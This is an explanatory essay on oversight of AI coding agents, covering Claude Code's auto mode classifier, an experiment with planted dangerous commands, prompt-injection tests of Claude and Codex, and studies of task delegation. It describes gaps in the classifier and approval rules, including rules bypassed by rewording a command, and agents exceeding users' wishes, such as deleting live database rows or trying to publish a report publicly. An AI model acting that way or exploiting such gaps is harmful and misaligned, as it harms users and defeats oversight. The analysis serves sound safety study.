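In the example, the agent rewrites the calculation at step 2. When the agent tries to save the change to the repository, the classifier checks the action and would normally allow it. The classifier would normally block a "force push", which overwrites the repository's history, unless the developer had specifically asked for one. In its configuration guide, Anthropic explains that a request to clean up the repository does not count as permission, but a request to force-push this branch does.

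According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account from March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, because someone may have planted instructions there. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning, and only actions that fail this check get a slower second one.

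The second look reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

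After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. The fallback helps when an agent keeps attempting actions the classifier forbids, but not when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous command. Such a command does not count towards either limit, and it resets the count of consecutive blocks.

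In an unattended run there may be nobody to prompt. The engineers wrote in March that Claude Code would end such a run at the limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five-role scale, a developer is an approver in Manual mode and closer to an observer in auto mode. Even in auto mode, she can interrupt the agent, and rules can still require an approval prompt for particular actions.

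### Who can choose another setting

Several parties can override the built-in default, but their powers differ:

| Party | What it can do | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Switch mode during a session or choose a personal default | An administrator can remove auto mode, and also the mode that skips all checks |
| Whoever manages a project's settings | Choose the starting mode for terminal sessions in that project | Cannot choose auto mode or the mode that skips all checks |
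| Organisation's administrator | Pin a default, remove auto mode, forbid particular actions | A pinned default alone does not stop developers from switching |
| Anthropic | Choose the built-in default, write the classifier's standard rules, turn auto mode off remotely | A default pinned by an administrator stays in force |

An administrator can keep auto mode and still require an approval prompt for certain actions, for example every attempt to save code to a shared repository. Such a rule matches the start of a command, so the same action written differently can go ahead without the prompt. Anthropic also warns that a developer's exceptions can override an organisation's softer rules for the classifier. The only rule a developer cannot override is an outright ban, which Claude Code applies before the classifier checks the action.

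Most of these powers matter only to people who use them. Vonk switched to auto mode voluntarily in June and accepted that "if it went wrong that was on me" (*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But Vonk points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. In the February study, about 80% of newcomers' sessions kept at least some prompts. Newcomers who leave the settings alone now get auto mode instead. Claude Code shows them a notice in their first auto mode session and asks people who had chosen another default whether they want to switch.

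In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for customers on Claude Enterprise and those who reach the models through its programming interface or a cloud provider, so that administrators could review it. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode their default in the coming month. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described this default on 28 September. An Enterprise customer keeps the approval prompts if it runs an older version or if its administrator has pinned Manual mode.

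Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, warns that teams may have switched to looser approval rules when they updated, without anyone signing off on the change. Ganglani calls the change quiet, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced its plan and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first. But a team whose software updates automatically may never decide whether to accept the change, even if it was notified.

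On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the default changes for them. The published evidence covers only Claude Code, where developers can test code before they release it and can usually undo an edit. According to the February study, checking an agent's output in other fields may take as much expertise as producing it, and some actions, such as emailing a customer, cannot be reversed.

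Anthropic can also change more than the default, and its changelog lists frequent adjustments to auto mode and the rules around it. On 9 November, for instance, Claude Code stopped asking for approval of actions taken by "mods", a type of add-on, even where a user's rule required it. Outright bans still apply to mods. A developer who wrote an "always ask me" rule in October therefore had a weaker rule in November, even though they hadn't edited it.

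Users also have some power over the vendor, at least when they notice a change. Alders (2026) gives an example in *Claude Code*, in an account that Alders says is mostly Claude's own research. A release on 1 July let the agent continue if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds. This resembles level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and a developer who stepped away briefly could miss the chance to decide. The release notes did not mention the change. One user filed a complaint that 384 others endorsed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 3 July.

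### The planted command

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm. The testers worked with the agent and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured.

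Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports the cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

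People would have caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, bringing the combined total to 943. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. A person who clicks through every prompt would add almost nothing as a second check. An attentive person who sees only a few doubtful cases might add much more, but the experiment did not include that arrangement.

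Anthropic attributes much of the problem to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. The testers' results partly support this. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. But 17% is already very poor for people who have barely started. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have had no reason to care.

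This second possibility is the main weakness of the study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment where none of their own customers, data or code were at risk, so approving whatever came up was a sensible and harmless way to finish a paid task. A developer whose own database was at stake would probably catch more than 13.6%, but this experiment can't show how much more. To match the classifier, she would have to catch 89% of such commands, or about 83% if the 52 real cases from March are the better guide. Few people who answer dozens of prompts a day are likely to manage that. Anthropic's engineers nevertheless wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

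The vendor also designed a comparison that counts only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions from March suggests that the classifier didn't do this, but that rate comes from a different test of an earlier version. Anthropic also cites Gusto, a customer at which about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful, but wrong blocks alone could account for that figure. They add up over a session just as false alerts add up over the checks on a CT scan. At 0.4% per action, and if the errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would contain at least one wrong block.

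Another objection is that auto mode lets the agent work longer, so it may attempt more dangerous commands. On the experiment's figures, 86.4% of dangerous commands get past people and 11% get past the classifier, so auto mode would let more through only if it led to nearly eight times as many attempts. Anthropic reports a far smaller increase in code changes, with auto mode users in companies proposing about 25% more than others. Compared with a careful reviewer who catches 80%, however, auto mode would lose its advantage if it led to even twice as many attempts.

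### Harm in real sessions

Evidence from real work avoids the problem of indifferent testers. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

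Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled or had safer projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm overall. Without the number of sessions behind each percentage, the result could reflect a large benefit or none.

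Manual approval also didn't cover every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all checks. Auto mode adds review where these developers had none, so the case for it is much stronger for them. Anthropic's engineers made the same case in March, when they wrote that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the trouble.

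### Approving a plan and approving a command

Users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve commands with little thought.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are routine and a perfectly attentive reviewer might approve just as many. The planted command does show that many approvals were careless, at least among the testers. People who reject a plan usually want a different design, and the option on the screen is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The 39% rejection rate therefore measures how often people want something else, not how often they detect danger. Nobody has reported planting a harmful step in a plan to see who would notice.

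Still, there are good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than individual commands. A developer reviews a plan once, in ordinary language, and can compare it with what she wants, which she knows better than anyone else. She may have to approve dozens of commands a day, each in a notation that hides its effects, and work out what they would do to files she may not have open. Similarly, if the agent at the router firm's support desk proposed refunding every customer affected by the last update, the manager would know at once whether she agreed. She would find it much harder to judge the database command that carried out the refunds.

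This suggests that people should decide on goals and limits and leave the checking of individual steps to software. Claude Code now encourages roughly this, since the first option when a developer approves a plan is to continue in auto mode. But a plan can't cover what the agent has not yet found. In one incident that Anthropic says auto mode prevented among its own staff, a plan to upload a report would have looked fine, but the upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

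Claude's questions could fill part of this gap, because they arise during the work. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. In February, Anthropic had called these stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train models to make them. The classifier can block a harmful command, but it does not replace these stops. If Claude has misread the invoice rules, each command that builds the wrong calculation is harmless, so the classifier will let it through.

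### Codex and the problem of planted instructions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has comparable settings. Auto-review is its counterpart to auto mode, and Full Access corresponds to Claude Code's mode without checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test both products against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with these results:

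| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier prevents attacks, because almost no attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it either. The Codex rows are better evidence that an automated check helps, since about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review. Comparing the two companies from this table requires caution. Anthropic paid for the test, and the testers had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, which might make them more or less effective against another company's models. The test also left out the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results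 appeared.

A different outside test did find attacks that the classifier missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, which then missed 7% of Apollo's full set, down from 12%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so it had not simply memorized the examples.

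Willison (2026), who often writes about the security of AI tools, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also sketches an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. He would prefer that agents run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

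Isolation seems right for the most serious risks because it does not depend on a person's or a model's judgement at the moment of action. An agent that cannot reach the customer database cannot delete it, however tired the reviewer is. But somebody must decide beforehand what each job requires. Anthropic's engineers describe isolation as safe but laborious, since every new capability needs its own configuration. Developers can combine it with auto mode, though the company still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

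### What an auditor would find

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, agrees that approving actions one at a time had stopped working, but objects that teams still need to give auditors a record of what ran unattended and why. A record of what ran is fairly easy to produce, because Claude Code keeps transcripts of its sessions and lists the actions that the classifier has blocked. An organisation can also have each block reported automatically.

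The reasons for an approval are harder to supply, because the classifier allows most actions after a quick first check that gives a yes or no without an explanation. If one of these commands is later found to have exposed customer records, the transcript will show the command and the developer's original request, but not why the classifier treated the request as covering the command. A manual approval would at least have linked the command to a person, though the experiment suggests that person quite possibly hadn't read it.

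Auto mode also makes it less clear who is responsible for what the agent does. A developer who turns on the mode without checks must first accept that responsibility in a warning dialog. Auto mode requires no such acceptance, and since August many developers have been in it without choosing it. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. After an accident, an employer could reasonably ask the developer why she had not reviewed the command, and she could reasonably answer that the tool never showed it to her.

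## Studies of who allocates tasks better and what people want to keep

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code compared how well people and a classifier spot a dangerous command. It did not test whether people or machines are better at the earlier step of deciding which cases need a person. The best-known results on that decision favour the machine, but they come from an image classifier, and the evidence on language models is mixed. Surveys find that many people are willing to hand over work but want some part in how it gets done.

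### The deferral rule

Computer scientists call the problem "learning to defer": a system has to learn which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The ideal rule gives each case to whichever party has the lower expected cost of error plus cost of time. Let $p_{AI}$ and $p_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person get a case right, $C_e$ the cost of a mistake and $C_t$ the cost of the person's time. If the AI's time costs next to nothing, the person should get the case when

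$$(1-p_H)\,C_e + C_t < (1-p_{AI})\,C_e \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p_H - p_{AI} > \frac{C_t}{C_e}$$

Her lead in accuracy has to be larger than the cost of her time as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

Suppose the support desk at the router firm must decide 100 refund requests. Sixty are easy, and the AI gets 98% of them right while the employee gets 90%, perhaps because she is bored. Of the forty hard ones, the AI gets 60% right and the employee 80%.

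| Who decides | Easy cases right (of 60) | Hard cases right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58.8 | 24 | 82.8 |
| Employee alone | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| AI takes the easy cases, employee the hard ones | 58.8 | 32 | 90.8 |
| Employee hands over half at random | 56.4 | 28 | 84.4 |

The employee is more accurate than the AI overall, but the firm still does better if the AI takes the easy requests. If she hands over half of the requests at random, the firm does worse than if she had decided them all herself.

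Costs can change which split is best. If a mistake costs the firm 50 euros and the employee's time costs 5 euros per request, the ideal split costs 660 euros in total, compared with 860 for the AI alone and 1,200 for the employee alone. If her time costs 15 euros per request, her 20-point higher accuracy on a hard case saves only 10 euros, less than the cost of her time. The rule then gives every request to the AI, and the firm accepts eight more mistakes per hundred requests. A customer who doesn't get her money back might put a higher price on a mistake than the firm does.

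Somebody also has to recognise the hard cases. If the allocator sorts a share *q* of each kind correctly, the expected number of right answers in this example is

$$78 + 12.8\,q$$

Sorting the requests by guesswork (*q* = 0.5) gives 84.4. The split beats the employee working alone only if the allocator sorts more than 62.5% of the requests correctly.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this requirement in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. The allocator must have enough information about each party to identify the cases where that party is better, which gets harder as the person's expertise grows. It becomes impossible when she relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned from caring for the same patient for years. Nobody could beat an ideal model on information they both have, so a person could improve on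 it only by using information the allocator cannot observe. Because real models are not ideal, people can beat them on shared information too. An allocator at the desk could learn from past results that the AI does badly on complaints about a certain adapter, but it could not account for the employee's conversation with this customer last week.

### People and an image classifier

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who delegate to an AI with an AI that delegates to people. The main experiment, run in August 2018, used Inception v3, an image classifier that predates today's general models.

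The working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019) describes an experiment with 449 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. One group worked alone. Another group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could hand it any image, but did not see its answer. In the reverse arrangement, the AI handed people every image for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people working alone.

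| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation | 89.9% |

People gained so little from delegating that the difference could be due to chance, and they still did worse than the AI alone. The AI gained ten points by delegating to people less accurate than itself. Only three of the 146 pairings in which the AI delegated did worse than the AI alone.

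The people in the last group labelled all 100 images, though, and the researchers worked out afterwards which ones the AI would have assigned to them. People who receive only the images that are too hard for the AI might concentrate harder or lose heart, and the 87% doesn't account for either effect.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the difference to metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one does and doesn't know. In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each image, from 1 to 4. When the researchers explained a sensible strategy, to delegate every image rated below 4, people delegated 34% of images instead of 13%, so dislike of the AI was not the problem. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, and to 77.5% when the software enforced the strategy. People's certainty fell as difficulty rose on fairly easy images, but it had no clear relation to difficulty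 on images that fewer than 70% of people could label, so people delegated those almost at random.

People had a rough idea of when they were guessing. In the group without a strategy, they were right on 43% of the kept images they were least certain about and 87% of those they were most certain about. But they couldn't tell one difficult image from another. The classifier's confidence was much more useful. Based on its scores, it should have classified about 77 of the 100 images correctly, which matched its actual result of 77.

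Two later checks support the finding. In the first, telling people the right answer and the AI's answer after every image did not improve their delegation. In the second, the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. The AI could still gain nine points by delegating to people, even though people alone were right only 48% of the time.

### Language models that hand over work

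A general-purpose language model does not necessarily estimate its own accuracy as well as that classifier did. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had called a comment toxic. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

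Their version of the deferral rule treats the person as always right, so a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{C_t}{C_e}$$

If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75%. This version would escalate too often at the router desk. If the employee's time costs 5 euros and a mistake costs 50, it would send her a request that the AI has a 75% chance of getting right. Her own chance on a hard case is only 80%, and the difference isn't worth the cost of her time.

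The models' thresholds for acting rather than escalating varied widely. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when its prediction had a 53% chance of being right. For GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, the figure was 91%. The thresholds for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were 56% and 81%. A firm that replaced one of these models with the other from the same developer could therefore shift a lot of work between people and software without changing the prompt. The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition that the researchers examined.

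Some models chose better when the prompt stated the cost of a mistake and they could reason at length before choosing. With both changes, the smaller Qwen model went from making the right choice 62% of the time to 79%, and GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, the Qwen model made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of data left out of its training.

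That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts stated how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was. Without that figure, the fine-tuned model made one up and was right only about 84% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule but, like the people in the photograph experiment, still could not reliably assess its own ability. The eight models include none of the strongest now available, and newer ones may do this better.

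Other studies give further reason to test a model before trusting it to allocate tasks. In a "delegate game" in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. xAI's Grok 3 tended to delegate without offering good reasons. In one explanation, it noted that the teammate had answered 5 of 50 questions correctly, but it delegated anyway as a test. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models had inconsistent preferences when asked to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms, and then to bet on one or the other after seeing how each had performed.

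### People who work with agents

Recent experiments on delegating to language-model agents fit the older results fairly well. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students complete 16 tasks in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Some students had only the ordinary screens, some also had an AI assistant, and some were told to use the assistant as much as possible. Students with the assistant clicked and scrolled less but did not finish significantly faster.

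Delegation depended more on the student than on the task, although the deferral rule would have students choose task by task. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much students used the assistant. The researchers found no sign that students kept risky operations such as deletion for themselves, perhaps because the users and posts belonged to a system built for the study and nothing real was at stake.

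He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, looked at involvement in two separate stages. Their 248 participants worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its error rate says little about current agents. The pattern of help and harm is more interesting:

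| Percentage of correct results | Watched only | Corrected actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Changing an alarm (sound plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| A trip to Japan (sound plan, agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

People fixed some bad plans but made some good ones worse, and on average the two effects nearly cancelled out. Being involved in both stages also made the work more tiring. The best arrangement depended on whether the agent had made a mistake and at which stage, and users did not know this beforehand.

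The study also suggests that people who miss a dangerous command may miss a bad plan too. Three of the six plans were flawed, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit plans trusted each flawed one to produce a correct result. Claude Code's users reject a much larger share of plans, but they are judging plans for their own software. The participants had to check plans for someone else's errand against a written description, and one of the flaws broke a formatting rule they had just learned in a tutorial.

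Better information might help people delegate. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing users how well a model does on each type of task, and bringing in a second model as an auditor where the risk seems higher. The performance figures come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They would show a user which model people tend to prefer for tax questions, for example. They would not show whether she would do better herself, which is the information people lack most if Fügener and colleagues are right.

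### What workers and users would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked people about their own jobs. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford researchers surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. They also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do at the time. Both groups used a Human Agency Scale, which runs from full automation to constant human involvement:

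| Level | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles it entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do it best |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete it |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, meaning that their average rating was above the middle of a five-point scale. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable answers, was that automation would free time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, and those in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. One of them wanted "no content creation" from AI but did want it to make the workflow less tedious.

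Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, equal partnership. Only editors mostly chose H5. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues interpret the level workers chose as the level they want, but their question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answers H4 may want to stay in charge, or may doubt that the agent can manage alone. Among the 28% of participants who expressed worries about AI at work, distrust of its accuracy was the most common theme, well ahead of fear of losing a job. Some of the gap between workers and experts therefore probably reflects disagreement about what agents could do in early 2025, and it might shrink as workers see better ones. The results for individual tasks are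 also rough, since each task received only about eight ratings on average.

People's preferences outside work look similar. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life, with each person judging one use from each area. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People chose full automation in 15% of answers and no automation in 16%. They trusted a human worker and a team of a person and an AI about equally, and both more than an AI agent alone.

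People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, and this was the strongest association in the study. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas but did not predict how much people would delegate once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

The survey also asked those willing to use AI for a task how they wanted it to work. Many would let the AI do the task but wanted to keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy".

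The survey is better evidence that people want to share the work with AI than that most of them insist on the final say. In about 48% of the usable answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task, in 66% they asked it to assist, and in 25.6% they asked for both. In only 8.8%, about 190 of 2,156 answers, did they explicitly reserve review, approval or final authority for a person. The true share could easily be larger, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people who take their final say for granted might not mention it.

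### Whether the better allocator should decide

The argument for letting AI allocate tasks is that it gets better results. In the photograph experiment, people who delegated got 74 of 100 images right, and an AI that delegated got 87. If the images had been medical cases, 13 more patients in every 100 would have received the right answer. A worker's wish to choose her own cases seems a weak reason to deny patients that improvement, and her control does little good anyway if she hands over hard cases more or less at random.

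This argument is strong when mistakes hurt someone other than the worker and when someone has tested how well the machine allocates tasks in that job. Most of the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied would have failed that test. Even when a machine passes, its accuracy doesn't settle every question.

One of them is consent. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five errands. Students felt "delegation regret" when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. The feeling was strongest when the agent emailed a professor. Students trusted the agent least with that errand, and their wish to approve its actions averaged 4.65 out of 5. Checking the files for a graded assignment had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction, apparently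 because the student could verify the result before anyone else saw it. The group is small, and the students in Dizon's experiment did not avoid delegating deletions. Still, the objection makes sense, because an email sent in someone's name commits them to something they did not authorise, however well written it is.

However, a person can consent without deciding every case. The student could agree once that the agent may send routine emails and must ask about the rest. Consent protects the authority to set and withdraw that rule, which a machine can apply without having that authority. At the router firm, the messages go out in the firm's name, so the employee's consent matters less than the student's did.

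A more practical objection is that a machine that allocates well today can make people less skilled at their share of the work. If the AI takes all the easy refund requests, the employee loses the ordinary cases that taught her what an unusual one looks like. In the worked example, if her accuracy on hard cases falls from 80% to 68%, the whole advantage over her former accuracy of 86% disappears. Delegating is also a skill. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer autonomous runs give users fewer chances to step in, so their first instructions and final checks matter more.

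Fügener and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that people might find the difficult cases more interesting than the routine ones. Either way, the firm could keep the employee in practice by having the allocator send her ten easy requests in every hundred, which would lose the firm only 0.8 correct answers plus the cost of her time. The danger to skill is therefore a reason to change the allocation rule. It is a reason to take allocation away from the machine only if nobody will change the rule.

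Meaning is harder to fit into the rule. The economist Herbert Simon asked in 1973 whether society should deliberately sacrifice some efficiency to make work rewarding. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested how much people would sacrifice. They asked 800 US participants to play a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy, Δ, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy it than her usual task, *ρ*, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers then fitted the choices to

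$$P(\text{assign to the human}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{acc}}\,\Delta + \beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. The ratio of the two weights, $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$, is an exchange rate, and for the 200 participants who were told nothing about the stakes it was about 3.5. It took roughly 35 points of enjoyment to outweigh a ten-point lead in accuracy. The other 600 participants saw a label for the stakes of each project, and their rate was 3.0 at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes. Even when a project mattered a great deal, they did not ignore the worker's experience.

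The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models, and most responded to the stakes much more strongly than people. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 11 had exchange rates above 20, which in this study means they favoured the more accurate worker in practically any conflict. If a firm lets a model assign work, the choice of model determines how much employees' enjoyment counts.

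The participants were not managers, and the accuracy they gave up was that of an imaginary company. A customer with a faulty router might be less willing to accept extra errors. But the result shows that which allocation is better depends on what someone decides to count. A machine can find the split with the fewest errors, but it cannot determine from the error rates whether avoiding one more error justifies giving an employee an afternoon of work they hate.

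Responsibility raises a similar problem. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, analyse delegation by AI using principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party, the principal, has another do its work. When an AI hands out tasks, it is the principal. Unlike a human manager, software cannot explain why it kept a case from staff or bear the consequences if it was wrong. Fügener and colleagues, who favour delegation by the AI, concede that it means a loss of human control.

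In the refund example, the ideal split still produces 9.2 mistakes per hundred requests. The employee makes eight of them, on cases she has read. The AI makes the other 1.2, on easy cases that no person saw, so it would be unfair to hold the employee responsible for those. It would be fairer to hold the manager responsible, since she chose the rule, decided how much mistakes should count, and could have had more requests sent to a person. If the manager never chose a threshold, the firm is relying on the model's own, which may change with the next model.

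## Call centres and screenwriters: employers decide, unions bargain

A support desk manager can choose how to divide work between staff and software because her employer gave her that power. In most workplaces, staff have no formal say in this. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia each decided alone to move customer service work to AI, and each later reversed part of the decision. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from deciding alone, and won a contract that restricts how studios may use AI.

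### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. According to the company, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also claimed that the average query now took two minutes to resolve instead of 11 (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, The Star, 2025). Shares in Teleperformance, a large call centre company, fell sharply after the announcement.

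Klarna's figures covered volume and speed, and an average can look good while difficult cases go badly. The chatbot also started from a low baseline. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, later admitted that its phone menus and help pages had not been among the best. A decent help page might therefore have prevented some of the questions the chatbot answered.

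Fintech Takes, a newsletter, checked the claimed savings against the prospectus for Klarna's stock market listing. Customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by more in the year before the chatbot launched ($47 million) than in the year it launched ($37 million). The chatbot may have kept costs falling after easier savings had run out, but nobody can tell from these totals.

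In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. He gave no figures for the drop in quality, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or which customers it affected.

This was mostly not a retreat from AI, though many people took it as one. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, describes a pilot with two remote agents. Klarna hoped such agents would eventually replace the "few thousand" people who answered customers for its contractors, so the plan was largely to exchange one group of people for another. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, freelance service agents aside, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. The chatbot's share of the work also grew, to the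 equivalent of 800 agents by Klarna's count.

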